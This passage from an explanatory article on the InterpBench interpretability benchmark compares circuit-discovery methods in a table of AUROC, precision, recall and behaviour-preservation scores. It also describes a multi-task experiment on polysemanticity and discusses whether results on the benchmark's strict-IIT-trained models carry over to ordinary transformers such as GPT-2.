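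After removing duplicates, the paper trained on 25 models and tested on 16 whose programs and circuits were unrelated to those of the training models. It also adapted PGExplainer, a method for explaining the predictions of graph networks. The table shows four scores. Precision is the share of selected connections that are in the true circuit, and recall is the share of the true circuit that the method selects, both for circuits no larger than the true one. The last score measures how much of the model's behaviour the selected circuits preserve, averaged over different circuit sizes. The first three scores are medians and the last is a mean.

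| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.956 |
| Attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.945 |
| Attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.831 |
| Trained graph network | 0.945 | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.820 |
| PGExplainer, adapted | 0.887 | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.894 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | 0.855 | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.952 |
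| Subnetwork probing, nodes | 0.848 | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.861 |

(The graph network's AUROC comes from a different configuration than its other scores.)

The AUROC column uses every possible cut-off between selected and rejected connections. The paper's main evaluation uses ten fixed circuit sizes instead, and the ranking of the methods changes. Attribution patching with integrated gradients comes first, followed by PGExplainer at 0.950 and the graph network at 0.946. Removing the messages between edges lowers the graph network's score to 0.926, so the transformer's structure helps a little.

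A method can have a high AUROC and still identify circuits poorly, because the median true circuit contains only 5.7% of the connections. If 15 of 262 connections are in the circuit and a method ranks ten wrong ones above all of them, its AUROC is still 0.96, but ten of its top 15 choices are wrong. This is why methods with AUROCs above 0.95 missed over 40% of the typical circuit.

Preserving behaviour is also different from finding the circuit. Edge-level subnetwork probing preserved behaviour almost as well as ACDC but selected fewer of the true connections, while plain attribution patching did the reverse. On an ordinary language model, researchers can measure only how well a circuit preserves behaviour. The known circuits therefore reveal errors that the usual tests would miss, provided the answer key is right. (A smaller set of parts that works on its own may also be a legitimate alternative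 circuit.)

### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same components. Many neurons in large networks are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Evan and Garriga-Alonso tried to reproduce polysemanticity in models with known circuits by training several circuits to share MLPs.

They wrote four algorithms by hand: checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. The first token of each input identifies the task. The combined target causal model runs the algorithms and returns the answer for that task, and strict IIT trains one transformer to match it. The circuits share MLPs but keep separate attention heads.

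Training such a model raises new problems for swaps. A swap can change the task label but leave a token that the new task does not use, such as a letter in a bracket problem. Evan and Garriga-Alonso replace these tokens with random ones that the task allows, which probably makes some training targets arbitrary. Almost all random bracket strings are also unbalanced, so a transformer could get about 99% right by always answering "unbalanced". They therefore built a dataset with balanced strings and strings that are unbalanced in different ways, partly so that swaps would change the answer more often.

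Evan and Garriga-Alonso did not have time to check whether the shared neurons were polysemantic. They also did not get to the intended test of training sparse autoencoders (networks that break activations into features people can interpret) to see whether the autoencoders recover the algorithms' variables. They point out that a negative result would be ambiguous, since either the autoencoder or the strict IIT training could be the cause.

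### Does success or failure carry over to ordinary models?

Gupta and colleagues describe InterpBench as a "worst-case analysis", arguing that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in its models will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. The term is confusing because the argument assumes that InterpBench's models are an easy case. They should be, since they are small and each does one task.

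That follows only if large models share whatever caused the failure. Training until every swap succeeds may cause the small gradients, in which case a gradient-based method could fail on SIIT models and work elsewhere. Failure can also depend on the set-up. Plain attribution patching ranked last of the five methods in 2024, below both versions of subnetwork probing, but it ranked above both in the later AUROC scores, which used a partly different set of models. Gupta and colleagues themselves make an exception for sparse autoencoders, which they did not test because their models have too few features for the results to be meaningful. A poor result for an autoencoder would therefore be weak evidence about how well it works on a language model.

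When an interpretability method fails on finished SIIT models, researchers could look for the cause by also running it on SIIT models from an earlier stage of training, before the gradients become so small, or on ordinary transformers of the same size. If it does badly only on the finished SIIT models, the benchmark is a more likely cause than the method.

A method's success on these networks predicts even less about how it will perform on ordinarily trained ones. In InterpBench's version of the GPT-2 circuit, swaps on each aligned component changed the answer in 48% to 100% of cases, and swaps on unaligned components did so in at most 0.1%. In GPT-2 itself, the averages were 2.8% for aligned components and 0.9% for unaligned ones. Strict IIT trains the wide gap into InterpBench's network, so any method that looks for large effects can find the circuit easily. In GPT-2, where backup heads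 can compensate for a missing part, the same method may find no clear boundary between the circuit and the rest of the network. The realism tests give some reason to expect similar results on small, ordinarily trained transformers that do the same tasks, but no evidence about large models.

Researchers could make the test harder in ways that matter for language models. One option is to write backup mechanisms into the target causal model, so that the known correct algorithm includes them. Another, suggested by Evan and Garriga-Alonso, is to fine-tune a pretrained model such as GPT-2 small with strict IIT until a published circuit accounts for nearly all of the model's performance on the circuit's task. The circuit would then be part of a network that had learned everything else through ordinary training.
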